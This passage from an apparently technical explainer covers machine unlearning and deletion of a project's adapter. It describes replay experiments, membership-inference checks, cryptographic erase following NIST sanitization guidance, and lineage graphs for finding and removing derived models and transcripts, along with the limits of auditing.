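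Abdullah X did not build the full controlling program, and the 2025 experiments used only 2,009 texts, 45 of them to forget. The first run started from a contaminated checkpoint and did not match. In a controlled run with a clean checkpoint, the weights and optimizer state matched exactly, but the run replayed only two updates. The replays of larger models in the 2026 revision are much better evidence that the method works.

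A model should score close to 0.5 on a membership inference test if it treats the 45 forgotten texts like any others. In the first run, the replayed model scored 0.423, outside the range that Abdullah X had set for acceptance. But the model retrained without those texts scored 0.411 and would also have failed, probably because the forgotten texts differed in wording from the comparison texts. Such a difference moves the score away from 0.5 even if the model has seen neither group. It would have been better to compare the replayed model's score with the retrained model's, which differed by 0.012.

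A miscalibrated test could cause this workflow to reject a correct deletion. Suppose the lab deletes adapter k perfectly and the remaining system scores 0.42. The program would reject the deletion and eventually run a full replay. The replay would produce the reference model, which would fail the same test and stay out of service.

The other tests could hardly have detected a leak, because the toy model had learned almost nothing. Its perplexity on retained text fell only from about 50,400 to 45,400 during training, while assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257. Attempts to extract forgotten texts failed completely, but they probably would have failed before the unlearning too.

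### Destroying the adapter file

An ordinary delete command usually removes a file's directory entry and leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. Deliberately overwriting the file is unreliable on flash storage, which most modern drives use. These drives spread writes over many cells to reduce wear and keep spare cells that the user can't address, so the new data may land in different cells from the old. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage where the user can reach only 900.

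The draft describes three levels of sanitization. Clearing a device protects its data against simple recovery through the normal interface, for instance by overwriting. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, though the device may stay usable. Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unusable. Chandramouli and Hibbard published the current edition of the guide in September 2025, replacing one from 2014. It now refers readers to other standards for most details of technique, according to a summary of the changes by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

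These methods suit a lab that is retiring a disk better than one that wants to erase a single adapter. Purging a whole drive also erases every other project on it, and backups may be in a cloud service whose disks the lab can't touch. The draft says that cryptographic erase may be the only viable option for cloud storage. For adapter k, it would work as follows:

1. Before saving the adapter for the first time, the lab generates a random key for project k alone and encrypts the file with it.
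2. Every backup and replica holds only the encrypted file. A key server releases the key to machines that have permission to run the adapter.
3. When the project closes, the lab destroys the key and every copy of it. All the encrypted files become unreadable at once, including any the lab has lost track of.

Each compartment needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would erase every adapter that uses it. If the key server has its own backups, or lets administrators restore a deleted key for some weeks, the adapter is not gone until those backups are erased and the restore period ends. According to NIST's summary, the final guide adds advice on sanitizing keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages.

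Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that a machine has already decrypted. A server running adapter k holds the adapter's weights in memory and may have written a decrypted copy to a local cache or crash report. The draft counts memory as a storage medium, though ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The lab should therefore stop every server that loaded the adapter, clear the caches and switch the machines off before restarting them. A merged build stored under another key must be deleted separately.

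An auditor can check some of this directly by picking a few backups and watching the lab try and fail to open them. The draft also includes a sample certificate for documenting sanitization, which would suit the lab's deletion record.

### One revocation from start to finish

To find everything that depends on project k, the lab needs lineage records, which list the data and models that went into each stored item. Together they form a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever the lab made from it. A simple version for project k has these arrows:

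- project documents → adapter k and the router
- adapter k → merged build and transcripts
- merged build → more transcripts
- transcripts → student

The router learned to recognise the project from sample documents. The student is a smaller general model that the lab trained from W₀ on 200,000 transcripts, 12,000 of which came from agents using adapter k or the merged build.

When the project closes, the lab withdraws everybody's access and stops the project's agents before deleting anything. If it deleted first, an agent could keep writing transcripts that nobody had listed. The lab then starts from the project documents and follows every arrow until it finds nothing new. The search also finds 500 transcripts that the student wrote after its release, which also count as descendants of project k. It does not reach W₀ or the other projects' adapters.

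| Item | What the lab does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter k | Destroys the key, the decrypted copies and the training checkpoints | Deleted |
| Merged build | Destroys every copy and serves W₀ from its untouched file | Deleted |
| Transcripts | Deletes the 12,000 from project k and the 500 from the student | Deleted |
| Passages copied into emails and notes | Searches for the project's name, canaries and key phrases | Approximately cleaned |
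| Router | Fits it again from the other projects' samples | Rebuilt |
| Student | Unlearns the project for temporary use, then retrains from W₀ on the other 188,000 transcripts | Approximately cleaned for nine days, then rebuilt |

The student is the slowest item because retraining it takes nine days. The partner has agreed to let staff use an approximately unlearned copy during that time. Without this agreement, the lab would have to switch the student off on the first day. Once the new student is ready, the lab destroys both the original and the unlearned copy, since each still depends on the partner's data.

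The lab can never be sure it has removed all the copied information. A colleague may have described the result in an email without using any of the lab's search terms, and the lineage records don't cover email. The lab should tell the partner this and exclude email from its certificate of deletion.

The auditor then compares the hash of W₀ with the one the partner received before the project. Refitting the router takes little compute, so the auditor can repeat the whole calculation and check that the result is identical. For the student, the auditor confirms that none of the 12,500 deleted transcripts is on the new training list and replays a sample of the steps. Finally, the auditor gives the live system 300 prompts about the project and compares the answers with those from W₀.

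All of these checks can pass while a descendant survives, if somebody made it without recording it in the graph. Suppose an engineer exported transcripts to a spreadsheet and trained an experimental model on them. The graph doesn't contain that model, so the lab never looks for it, and every statement in the signed manifest is still true.

To reduce this risk, the lab can also list every model file on its servers and require a complete record of each one's inputs, traced back to W₀ and named documents. The lab treats any model without such a record as a descendant of project k until somebody shows otherwise. The engineer's experimental model would fail this check, but the lab would probably also delete or retrain some harmless models whose owners had kept poor records.
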